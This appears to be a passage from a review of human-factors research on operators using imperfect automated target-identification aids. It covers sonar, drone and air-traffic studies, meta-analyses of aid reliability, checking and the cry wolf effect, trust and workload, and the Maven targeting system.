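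The experimenters inserted artificial targets into real sonar data from practice missions and copied the interface that operators use. Each set of images held ten targets, five of them of the type that mattered most in that session. Real operators may search whole sets of images that contain no targets. In sessions with the aid, a dashed circle marked each possible target of the main type, and the operator had to accept or reject it. The aid missed some targets and marked some other objects, at rates that matched those of systems in use. The experimenters kept these rates secret for security reasons, so readers cannot calculate the aid's positive predictive value (PPV) or tell which error was more common.

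The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, starting at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three.

When the operators were rested, the aid made no detectable difference to their accuracy. They found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it, and their false alarm rates were 82% and 80%. These false alarm rates are high because the calculation leaves out the many harmless objects that operators ignored, so they are not comparable with rates in other studies. Sessions took an average of 103 minutes with the aid and 89 without it, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Some extra time would be expected, because operators had to accept or reject each circle before they labelled the object and rated their confidence.

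The circles may have failed to help because these targets were harder to recognise than to find. Rested operators rejected about 22% of the correct circles they saw, close to the 21% of targets they missed without the aid. A circle shows the operator where to look, but does not make a blurred sonar shadow easier to identify. Operators also had up to three hours and could scroll back, so targets could not pass by too quickly to be seen, as they can on live video.

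They accepted about 27% of the incorrect circles. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonably good use of an imperfect aid, but accepting a circle on a harmless object could lead to a vehicle being sent to investigate it.

The operators became very sleepy as the night went on, but their hit rate with the aid stayed between 78% and 81%. They also worked faster, and the last session took only 73 minutes. Nobody worked without the aid when tired, so the study could not test whether it protected them from fatigue. A second night was not possible because the operators were available only for a limited training period. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are a more likely explanation than the aid, because trained operators in an earlier study by the same research group had also maintained their accuracy through a similar period without one.

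Fatigue may have affected the operators' judgement of their own work. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 when rested to 2.5 in the last session, while their confidence in correct detections did not change. In real missions, the navy uses these ratings to help decide which equipment to send to confirm or destroy an object. Trust in the aid fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, but operators accepted and rejected its circles about as often as before. The tired sessions always came last, so repeatedly seeing the aid's errors could also have lowered trust.

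The experimenters asked about sleepiness but not workload. The shorter sessions do not show whether the work became easier, because people may also finish sooner when they want to go to bed.

The operators also had to learn from experience how reliable the aid was. Smith and colleagues write that imperfect automation can help if operators understand its limits, citing De Visser and Parasuraman's (2011) study of people supervising several robotic vehicles. Researchers studying mine detection have tested this by telling operators the aid's error rate.

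The sonar experiment used a single aid, so it could not compare the effects of misses and false alarms. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, made that comparison in a study of air traffic controllers, who used an aid to detect aircraft on conflicting courses. With reliable automation, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand, but their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. They tended to do worse with a miss-prone aid than with a false-alarm-prone one, though this difference was only marginal. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, false alarms did more harm. An aid's errors evidently still affect trained operators, and there is no sign here that training makes false alarms more harmful than misses.

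### Aircrew checking proposals from drones

Future fighter crews may have to judge targets proposed by accompanying drones while flying their own aircraft. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this task with 40 military aircrew, whose average age was about 24. They wore virtual-reality headsets and flew low over terrain for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a flash and a sound announced a proposal. A cockpit display showed a target and a reference object, with a statement about their relative positions. The crew member had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

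The experimenters wrote the proposals in advance and made half of them wrong, so the PPV was 0.5. At first, the aircrew misjudged about half of the proposals, so they would have been just as accurate if they had accepted every one without looking. They took between seven and eight seconds over each proposal, or about 75 seconds of the flight for every ten.

Schuler's rule for when to check an alarm fails here because a check that is no better than a guess takes time and attention without improving the operator's decision, whatever the PPV. Checking could be worthwhile only if the operator had a better display, more time or more practice.

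Practice helped considerably. Eighteen of the aircrew spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 proposals, with feedback after each one. The other 22 had no training. All 40 flew again the next day.

| | Before | After, trained | After, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals judged wrongly | 48% trained group, 51% untrained group | 25% | 43% |
| Response time | 7.5 s trained group, 7.9 s untrained group | 6.0 s | 7.1 s |
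| Workload rating | 14.0 trained group, 14.4 untrained group | 12.5 | 13.2 |

The trained group made about half as many errors as before and answered faster, but its workload rating fell by about as much as the untrained group's. Hurault and colleagues suggest that both groups were getting used to the simulator, and that the ratings reflected the whole flight rather than the ten short judgements. They used four of the six NASA-TLX scales, so these scores are not comparable with the 61 to 78 of the gunner experiment.

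Everyone received proposals on both flights, so the experiment cannot show how much workload the proposals added to flying. Hurault and colleagues also do not report how well the aircrew flew. Some aircrew might have answered better by paying less attention to the terrain, and the training group might have needed to do this less after practice.

Unlike flagged distractors, the wrong proposals gave the wrong location for a target and did not require the crew to decide whether an object was a target at all. Practice at reading directions from a display might therefore do little to help a pilot tell a truck from a shed.

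## What pooled analyses of many experiments show

Most of the experiments so far tested two or three aids on one task, often with fewer than 15 people using each aid. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can cover a wider range of aids and detect effects too small to show up in one experiment. It often fits a line to the results, for example to relate an aid's reliability to its effect on performance.

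Such a line can mislead if the experiments differ in more than reliability. Suppose one laboratory tests 60% reliable aids on an easy task and another tests 95% reliable aids on a very hard one. People in the second laboratory will probably gain more from their aids, and the whole difference will appear to come from reliability, although part of it comes from the task. A laboratory that contributes many results also pulls the line towards the results for its own task.

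### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon published the best-known pooled analysis of imperfect aids in 2007. They collected 35 comparisons of people working with and without an aid. Schuler counts 20 source studies, while Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16. Reliability, the share of cases the aid got right, explained 41% of the variance in the results. Performance fell as reliability fell. At about 70% reliability the aid stopped helping, and below that people tended to do worse with it than without it.

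According to Rein and colleagues, a comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons in studies with several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. The 95% confidence interval for the crossover ran from 63% to 77%.

Statistical significance depends on the number of participants, so a small experiment could score 0 even if the aid made a real difference. The drone-video experiment by Carretta and colleagues, with six people in each group, would have scored 0 for targets found. The analysis also included only studies in which participants could see the raw data and knew, or had learned in training, that the aid made errors. The 70% rule therefore does not cover an operator who believes the aid is perfect.

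Wickens and Dixon also found that people with a poor aid kept up their performance on the concurrent task, and that the extra load mostly affected the task the aid was supposed to help with. An operator with a poor target aid might still steer well and answer the radio on time, but find fewer trucks or take longer to find them. The pilots in the eye-tracking drone simulation showed this pattern, flying steadily but monitoring the gauges less well.

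People do not always manage to maintain their performance on the second task. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students steered worse with the unreliable aids, perhaps because the experimenters had asked them to give both tasks equal attention.

Wanting to protect another task may also explain why people follow poor aids instead of checking them. Wickens and Colcombe put the crossover at about 75% and note that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

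### A second analysis of the same question

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead was accurate enough to appear on the radar controller's screen. They measured the size of each effect in standard deviations instead of relying on its statistical significance, left out studies that didn't properly compare aided with unaided work, and added three others. This gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

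The crossover was similar, at 65%, but its confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variance, and this fell to 13% without two extreme results from a single visual search study.

Six of the twelve studies tested aids at two levels of reliability. The figures below are averages of the effects that Rein and colleagues list for each level, in standard deviations. A negative value means people did worse with the aid than without it.

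| Task | Less reliable aid | Its effect | More reliable aid | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | 64% | −0.58 | 80% | −0.18 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | 0.07 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Car driving | 71% | 1.07 | 96% | 1.69 |
| Combat identification | 75% | 0.75 | 88% | 1.59 |
| Visual search | 75% | 1.43 | 95% | 6.12 |
| Signal detection | 95% | 0.47 | 98% | 0.81 |

In every row the more reliable aid gave the better result, which is good support for the general claim that reliability helps. The support for a crossover at any particular level of reliability is much weaker, because an 80% reliable aid slightly harmed performance in the drone simulation, while a 75% reliable aid improved visual search by more than a standard deviation.

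All nine negative effects came from two studies by one research group, the early drone simulation and the gauge experiment, both of which included a second task. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossover to estimate. In the single-task studies, all 19 comparisons favoured the aid, including two from a visual search with an aid that was only 67% reliable. It is unclear whether the second task, the easily read gauges or something else about the two simulations caused the negative effects.

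The 70% figure is therefore a poor cut-off for target aids. It depends heavily on tasks in which people watched gauges. An aid with 0.6 reliability also helped people find camouflaged targets in the experiment by Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports clear benefits from automated aids on difficult decisions.

### What one reliability figure hides

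When targets are rare, reliability depends mostly on how often the aid leaves harmless objects unmarked. With 10 trucks among 1,000 objects, software that never marked anything would be 99% reliable. The aid that catches eight of the trucks is 60% reliable and fails the 70% test. If the designer raises the threshold until the aid catches only five, its reliability rises to about 86% and it passes.

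Rein and colleagues found that the measured reliability of the air traffic software depended on how many correct rejections they counted. The software was reliable enough when they counted every aircraft pair it had rightly ignored, many of them far apart. When they counted none of these pairs, its reliability fell below even the lower end of their confidence interval. They concluded that a correct rejection should count only if it gives the controller useful information. It is even less clear what to count for a target aid on live video, where every tree and patch of grass without a box could be a correct rejection.

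An aid's reliability also does not show whether its errors are false alarms or misses. Both unreliable aids in the gauge experiment were right 60% of the time, but Rein and colleagues calculate effects of −2.2 and −2.4 for the aid prone to false alarms and −1.0 and 0.4 for the one prone to misses.

The pooled data are too uneven to justify replacing reliability with a measure of one type of error. Neither PPV nor the hit rate had a statistically significant relationship with the benefit of an aid. A higher false alarm rate was associated with a smaller benefit (a correlation of −0.41), but with a larger benefit (0.42) after Rein and colleagues removed four influential results. Neither correlation was statistically significant. These studies therefore do not establish which type of error does more harm.

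### Whether the operator or the aid is better

More recent meta-analyses compare the human and the software with each other instead of looking for a fixed minimum reliability. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

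People can do better with an aid than without it and still show a loss of this kind. Suppose an operator classifies 60% of objects correctly alone and 75% with an aid that would get 80% right by itself. The operator has gained 15 percentage points, but the combination counts as a loss because it falls short of the aid's 80%.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports a larger average loss, 0.35 standard deviations. Its confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps with that of Vaccaro and colleagues (0.07 to 0.39), so the difference is weak evidence that combinations have become worse. AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update this meta-analysis with very little human involvement.

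The gauge experiment does not fit the average pattern, because the students were much better than the aids and still did worse with them. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled very different tasks, so an average gain can include losses on some of them. For target aids, losses like the one Zhou's students had with their most reliable aid may matter more as the software improves. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance on a detection task. But according to Schuler, people used the less reliable aid more efficiently.

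### How often people check

Performance alone does not show how much work people put into dealing with an aid's errors. Schuler's meta-analysis comes closer to measuring that work because it separates people who accepted the aid's answer without checking it from people who checked. Schuler and a colleague screened 20,485 records published between 1996 and mid-2021 and found 22 studies with usable data. In each study, people did at least two tasks at once, with an imperfect aid that gave yes-or-no answers.

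| Response | Average rate | Change for each 10-point rise in predictive value | Articles | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an alarm unchecked | 44% | +7.4 points (PPV) | 12 | 93 |
| Checked an alarm | 59% | −5.2 points (PPV) | 3 | 21 |
| Accepted silence unchecked | 60% | +8.9 points (NPV) | 9 | 82 |
| Checked during silence | 35% | −9.0 points (NPV) | 2 | 20 |

The two rates for alarms add up to more than 100% because they come from different sets of studies.

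People accepted the aid's answers more often, and checked them less often, when those answers were more likely to be right. Blind compliance changed with PPV about as strongly as blind reliance changed with NPV (p = 0.37 for the difference). Checking seemed to change more strongly with NPV than with PPV, but that difference was marginal (p = 0.08).

If the difference is real, unreliable silences cause at least as much extra checking as unreliable alarms. A 10-point fall in NPV would lead to nine more checks for every 100 silences, and a 10-point fall in PPV would lead to about five more for every 100 alarms. In a visual search, each check during silence also takes longer.

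People still checked alarms more often than silences on average, but the total number of checks also depends on how often each occurs. An operator who checked 59% of marked objects and 35% of unmarked ones would check about 240 marked and 210 unmarked objects if the aid marked 404 of 1,000. If a higher threshold reduced the number of marked objects to 140, the operator would check about 80 marked and 300 unmarked objects.

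An operator in the field would probably check fewer unmarked objects than this, because when only 1% of objects are targets, even an aid that guesses has an NPV of 0.99. The NPV can hardly fall below that, so checking would change little even if operators responded steeply to NPV. The pooled lines therefore predict that false alarms cause more of the checking in most searches for rare targets.

But a straight line may underestimate how strongly people respond to a drop in NPV when NPV is high. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, described by Schuler, lowering PPV from 90% to 70% reduced blind compliance by about 25%, and lowering NPV only from 98% to 93% reduced blind reliance by the same amount. Gérard and Manzey thought that people were trying hard to avoid overlooking a real fault. An operator searching for enemy vehicles has an even stronger reason to avoid misses, and might keep checking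 unmarked objects however rarely they turn out to be targets.

The evidence on checking is thin because the 41 data points come from only two or three articles. The difference between alarms and silence could reflect the displays or instructions in one or two laboratories. Schuler also related compliance only to PPV and reliance only to NPV, so the analysis cannot show whether false alarms make people check more during silence, as the steering results in the gauge experiment suggest they do.

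Many experimenters record only whether people's final answer agrees with the aid's, which is even less informative about load. If an aid has a PPV of 0.90, someone who checked every alarm perfectly would agree with 90% of its alarms, and might look like someone who trusted the aid and rarely checked.

Schuler also compared the line for blind acceptance with the line for checking. They cross at a PPV of about 70% for alarms and an NPV of about 60% for silence, so people mostly check below those values and mostly accept the aid's answer above them. Schuler notes that this is close to the 70% rule and concludes that people check about as much as they should. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the 70% rule refers to overall reliability, not PPV or NPV. Schuler's formula for when to check also makes the right switching point depend on how burdensome a check is, so a busier operator should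 start accepting the aid's answers at lower values.

Meta-analyses of workload have mostly covered automation other than target identification. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of drivers in partly automated cars. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* found that workload reliably falls when systems shift work between people and machines as conditions change. Neither study shows whether misses or false alarms from a target aid are harder to work with.

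People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low.

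## How workload and trust affect each other

A false alarm can add to an operator's load because it takes a few seconds to dismiss, and because the operator may then trust the aid less and check later marks more often. Load can also change how the operator uses the aid, because someone with no time to check a mark has to accept or ignore it. To show that one factor affects another, an experimenter has to change the first and observe the second. Much of the research on trust only records that two measures rise or fall together, which could also happen if a third factor, such as a run of bad advice, affected both.

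### From errors to distrust

Because experimenters cannot set a person's trust directly, they can vary the quality of an aid's advice and ask people how much they trust it. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 28 people, five of whom had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each participant ran four simulated 12-minute missions, sending drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The software suggested flight paths instead of marking targets. Its suggestions alternated between good and poor every three minutes, and a poor one might lead out of the search area or through smoke. Participants were not told about the changes, and they rated their trust on a five-point scale during the missions.

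In the first three minutes, trust averaged 2.98 with good suggestions and 2.66 with poor ones. The difference is small, but the experimenters decided which came first, so the quality of the advice caused it. When a mission opened with poor suggestions, participants also rejected more of the good ones over the whole mission. Similarly, an operator whose first few boxes surround sheds might later dismiss boxes around trucks. Distrust can also spread between devices, as it did from an unreliable drone to a reliable one in Jackson's experiment.

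People judge an error more harshly when its possible consequences are worse. Müller asked people to rate software that marks people near railway tracks, as a driverless train would need. In one experiment, 33 participants saw each original image next to the marked version and rated the software from 0 to 100. The average was 95 when it had marked everyone correctly, 79 when it had also marked an object such as a safety vest, and 65 when it had missed someone. The rating for a miss was 38 if the person was on the tracks close to the train and 80 if the person was far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the software could only detect people and could not judge danger, but they still rated it lower for dangerous misses.

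The participants rated performance, not trust or workload, and could see every error. When Jackson and colleagues made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, the two lowered trust about equally. Operators in the field usually notice false alarms more easily than misses, so false alarms could lower their trust in an aid more, even if they consider misses worse.

### From distrust to checking

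Participants in the search-and-rescue missions could look at the flight paths before deciding on a set of suggestions, or accept or reject the set without looking. They looked first at 81% of the 841 sets, rejected 96 without looking and accepted 23 without looking. People who had just given a high trust rating were more likely to accept suggestions without looking.

This link is only a correlation. A run of good suggestions could have both raised the trust rating and given people a sound reason to stop checking. The statistical test also treated 749 responses as independent, although they came from only 28 people, so the link is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

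The flight experiment with 44 people, in which trust partly explained the effect of reliability on agreement, has a similar weakness. The experimenters varied the system's reliability but only measured trust, so they could not rule out that reliability affected trust and agreement separately.

People can also check an aid's marks more often without any change in their attitude toward it. Someone who knows that half the marks are wrong has a good reason to check them, however they feel about the aid. In Schuler's drone experiment, participants used the feedback after each trial to adjust their responses to alarms and to silence separately, according to how often each was correct (the PPV and the NPV, respectively). One general level of trust would not easily produce that pattern.

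Distrust should add most to load when the operator doubts the aid but still thinks its marks are worth checking. An operator who considers nearly every mark worthless can ignore them all, which takes less effort than checking them.

### The cry wolf effect

After many false alarms, people often respond to alarms more slowly or stop responding at all. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. One example is the 16-second delay before pilots looked at the gauges in the eye-tracking drone simulation. The term describes only the behaviour, which can have causes other than distrust.

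Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied the effect in four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant where an alarm system inspected containers. A red light marked a container as faulty, and a green light marked it as fine. Students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they did sums to order chemicals. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and gained or lost two points for each decision about a container.

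The alarm had the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the aid in the truck example, but its PPV ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 because some groups saw many more faults than others. After a practice session, the experimenters told the students exactly how often the alarm had been right and wrong, so unlike many operators, they did not have to guess its reliability.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
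|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Time to check an alarm | Could not check | About 8 s | About 14 s | About 8 s |
| Other tasks | One | One | One | Two |
| Usual response at a PPV of 0.1 | Ignored | Checked | Checked | Ignored |
| Usual response at a PPV of 0.7 | Accepted | Checked | Checked | Accepted |
| Usual response at a PPV of 0.9 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

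In the first experiment, the students could not check the alarms. By the second half, those whose alarm had a PPV of 0.1 responded to only about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alarm had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Ignoring alarms was sensible when the PPV was below 0.5. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring every alarm earned an average of 1.6 points per alarm, while responding to every alarm lost the same amount. Another 16 students responded to some alarms and not others, although they could not tell which were true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms completely.

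Students in the second experiment could open a display that always showed whether the container was faulty, and the cry wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students with a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the session. Most checked nearly every alarm, even when nine in ten were false. An earlier experiment by Gérard and Manzey also found that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check the raw data.

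Students whose alarm system had a PPV of 0.1 checked almost everything and made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Those whose system had a PPV of 0.9 accepted most alarms, including many of the false ones, and made the right decision on 87%.

### What the checking cost

These two experiments also give a rough measure of the load that checking adds. In the groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, students sent an average of 75 orders on the other task when they could not check alarms and 61, about a fifth fewer, when they could. The alarm made the same errors in both experiments, but differences between the two sets of students may explain some of the gap.

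Figures from Manzey and colleagues suggest that most of the frequent checking of poor alarms was worthwhile, although they describe it as "over-checking" that wastes effort. The 14 lost orders were worth 21 points, and these groups faced about 47 alarms in each block of 100 containers. If the students checked nearly all of them, they lost less than half a point per check. Under Schuler's rule for when to check, a loss of that size makes checking the best choice for any PPV between about 0.11 and 0.89. Checking therefore clearly improved the score at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5, and made little difference at 0.1.

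The students did treat the two extremes differently. They usually checked at a PPV of 0.1 and usually accepted at 0.9, even though they could predict the right answer equally well at both and the points for each kind of error were the same. They evidently disliked the risk of ignoring a real fault more than the risk of acting on a false alarm. The chemical plant story may have encouraged this. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for following an aid than for ignoring it.

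An operator with the same dislike of misses may have a heavy workload from false alarms but show no cry wolf effect, because the effort of checking the alarms prevents it.

### From load to less checking

The third and fourth experiments made checking harder in two ways. In the third, each check took about 14 seconds instead of eight. Students checked slightly less, but they still checked most alarms with a PPV of 0.7 or lower. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. They also sent about as many orders as students with the shorter check had sent in their first block, so the extra seconds may have hindered them less than expected.

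In the fourth experiment, each check again took eight seconds, but students also had to replace coolant in the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order, earning 7.5 points for each completed exchange. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.7 accepted most of them without checking. At 0.3 and 0.5, checking remained the most common response.

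More work therefore made people more likely to ignore the worst alarms and more likely to accept the better ones. Other researchers have found these effects separately. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss and Dunn (2000), who found a stronger cry wolf effect under high workload, and McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), who found that busier people complied more with a moderately reliable aid.

Schuler's rule predicts much of this pattern. The two other tasks earned students about 163 points in a block, compared with 92 from the single task in the second experiment, so students lost more points for each second away from them. If the loss from each check rose in proportion, to about 0.8 points, checking would be worthwhile only between PPVs of 0.2 and 0.8. Students should then ignore alarms at 0.1 and accept them at 0.9, and most did. Their behaviour at 0.7 does not fit, because they should still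 have checked.

By this calculation, the cry wolf effect under load can be a reasonable response to a lack of time, though it may still be dangerous. If the penalty for ignoring a real fault had been 20 points instead of two, checking would have been worthwhile at any PPV above about 0.04. The truck aid's PPV falls below 0.04 when trucks are rare, so even with the larger penalty, a busy operator might do best to ignore its marks.

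Manzey and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that busy people trusted the alarm more. But they did not measure trust, and "more trust" is a strange description of students who ignored most of their alarms. The comparison of workloads is also weaker than the comparison of PPVs, because students were randomly assigned to a PPV, while those with one other task and those with two took part in separate experiments.

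Load affected responses to the green light at least as strongly. In the second experiment, lowering the NPV from 0.98 to 0.93 raised the share of green lights that students checked from almost none to about 40%. In the fourth experiment, the same change raised it only to about 9%. Busy students accepted more green lights without checking, so they had fewer chances to catch the alarm's misses.

Schuler's participants also gave up some accuracy at finding threats to focus more on a tracking task. The experimenters did not vary that task's difficulty, so the result shows which task participants prioritized but not how they would have responded to extra load.

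Less checking may also keep operators from correcting their trust in the aid. An operator who doesn't check the boxes won't learn that an ignored one contained a truck, and may not learn that an accepted one contained a shed. If nobody reports the outcome later, a busy operator can keep a wrong opinion of the aid for a whole mission. These experiments could not show this because the students had learned the alarm's record before the busy period began.

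### Poor visibility and wrong advice

Some researchers raise workload by making the image harder to see. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), people in virtual reality judged whether objects seen from a drone were targets, with a cue from a simulated AI. They were slower and less accurate in poor light. On average, they were right in 84% of all poor-light trials, but in only 43.5% of those where the AI's cue was wrong, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

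The participants followed many wrong cues, but this does not prove that load made them trust the AI too much. Poor light also weakens a person's own evidence, which is a good reason to give the AI's answer more weight. The reported averages imply that about 15% of the cues were wrong, so a person who followed every cue without looking would have been right about 85% of the time, as often as the participants were. Baker and colleagues report the effect of wrong cues only for poor light, so their results cannot show whether people would have resisted such cues better in good light.

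The timing of advice may also matter. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people did a similar task, always in poor visibility. A red or blue marker over each object showed the AI's answer, and participants had 2.5 seconds to respond. One version of the AI answered immediately, and the other was slower but more accurate. When the advice was wrong, people were right 50% of the time with the fast AI and 61% with the slow one.

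Speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. But people have more reason to follow a more accurate AI, so the higher accuracy should have made them worse at resisting its errors. They resisted them better, so the delay is a more likely explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the delay gave people time to form their own impression first. This fits Kunar's finding that people missed fewer cancers when they searched each mammogram before the marks appeared.

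### When trust ratings fail to predict behaviour

If trust determined how people use an aid, those who reported more trust should use it more. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute trials, each aviator managed four tasks at once, including tracking a target and responding to radio messages. They could hand any task over to automation that was 70% or 90% accurate, either at any time or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt.

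The kind of task predicted how much the aviators used the automation. They were more likely to hand over tracking and the management of fuel-like resources, which need constant attention, than radio messages or the monitoring of dials. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it, and whether it was 70% or 90% accurate made no significant difference.

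Ranes and colleagues also found that aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed prompts and 15.9 when they did not. This agrees with the chemical plant experiments, but it is only a correlation. High workload may have led them to accept help, or switching on and supervising the automation may have added to their workload.

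With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, because a simple correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The automation also did the tasks itself instead of marking possible targets, so the aviators were deciding whether to delegate work, not whether to believe a mark.

Greater use of the automation was associated with better performance but not with lower workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation after handing it a task. Similarly, a target aid may find extra trucks without saving the operator any effort if the operator searches the scene again after the aid has searched it.

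The search-and-rescue study did vary workload deliberately. Participants had four drones in two missions, and eight drones and an area about twice as large in the other two. They found 91% of survivors in the four-drone missions and 83% in the eight-drone missions. Neither their trust nor their responses to the software's suggestions changed detectably. Trust ratings also did not correlate meaningfully with mission success.

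This is weak evidence that load leaves trust unchanged, because the extra drones may not have made the work much harder. NASA-TLX scores rose only from 51 to 57, which just missed statistical significance. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that participants had enough spare capacity to check most suggestions in every mission. The larger area held the same number of survivors, so participants may have found fewer because the survivors were harder to locate, not because the participants were overloaded.

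### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives another example of similar trust and different behaviour. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomised who gave the advice and whether it was right.

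In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These shares include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%, adjusted for skill in the practice rounds and several other differences. Yet the two groups scored almost the same on a general measure of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

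Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison cannot establish this. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were also far better at the task, with 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the public. Since guessing would give 50%, many of the civilians may have followed the AI because they could not identify the aircraft.

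Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. They interpret this to mean that people are reluctant to use algorithms and that training does not reduce this reluctance. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it probably covers rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 44% may therefore include many trials in which the cadet agreed with the AI, which would make it a poor measure of distrust.

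The results for different descriptions of the adviser are more reliable, because the experimenters assigned the descriptions at random. Some participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that this was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other. The public changed theirs about equally often with both. Information about an aid can therefore change how people use the aid, at least if they have the background to understand the information.

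## Reports from military systems in use

Researchers cannot run controlled experiments on target identification aids in combat. Public information about systems in use comes from journalism, testimony, official tests and accident inquiries. These sources show how many targets staff handle, how fast they work and sometimes how they responded to a particular piece of advice from the aid. They rarely include a workload rating or a count of the aid's errors, so they cannot show how much load each error adds.

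These reports also reveal false alarms far more often than misses. An attack on the wrong building leaves victims, so journalists and investigators can trace the error that led to it. If an aid misses a rocket launcher and nobody else finds it, there is usually nothing to investigate. Most of the known cases are therefore false alarms that people accepted, regardless of how often each type of error actually occurs.

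### The work that Maven removes

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. The user can select a box, compare the available weapons and order a strike in the same program. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help staff query documents and find patterns among the detections.

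The military's first argument for Maven is that it can search video nobody would otherwise watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more than analysts could view. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a US Army account of an exercise, accordingly presents Maven as a "digital spotter". If nobody would otherwise search the images, even an aid that misses half the trucks is an improvement, provided someone has time to check the boxes it draws.

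Maven also saves staff from collecting data by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war.

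The software almost certainly removes a great deal of routine work, even allowing that an exercise is easier than a war and that Cukor and Stanley both have a stake in the programme. Its effect on workload depends on whether staff use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to handle more targets.

### Five thousand targets a day

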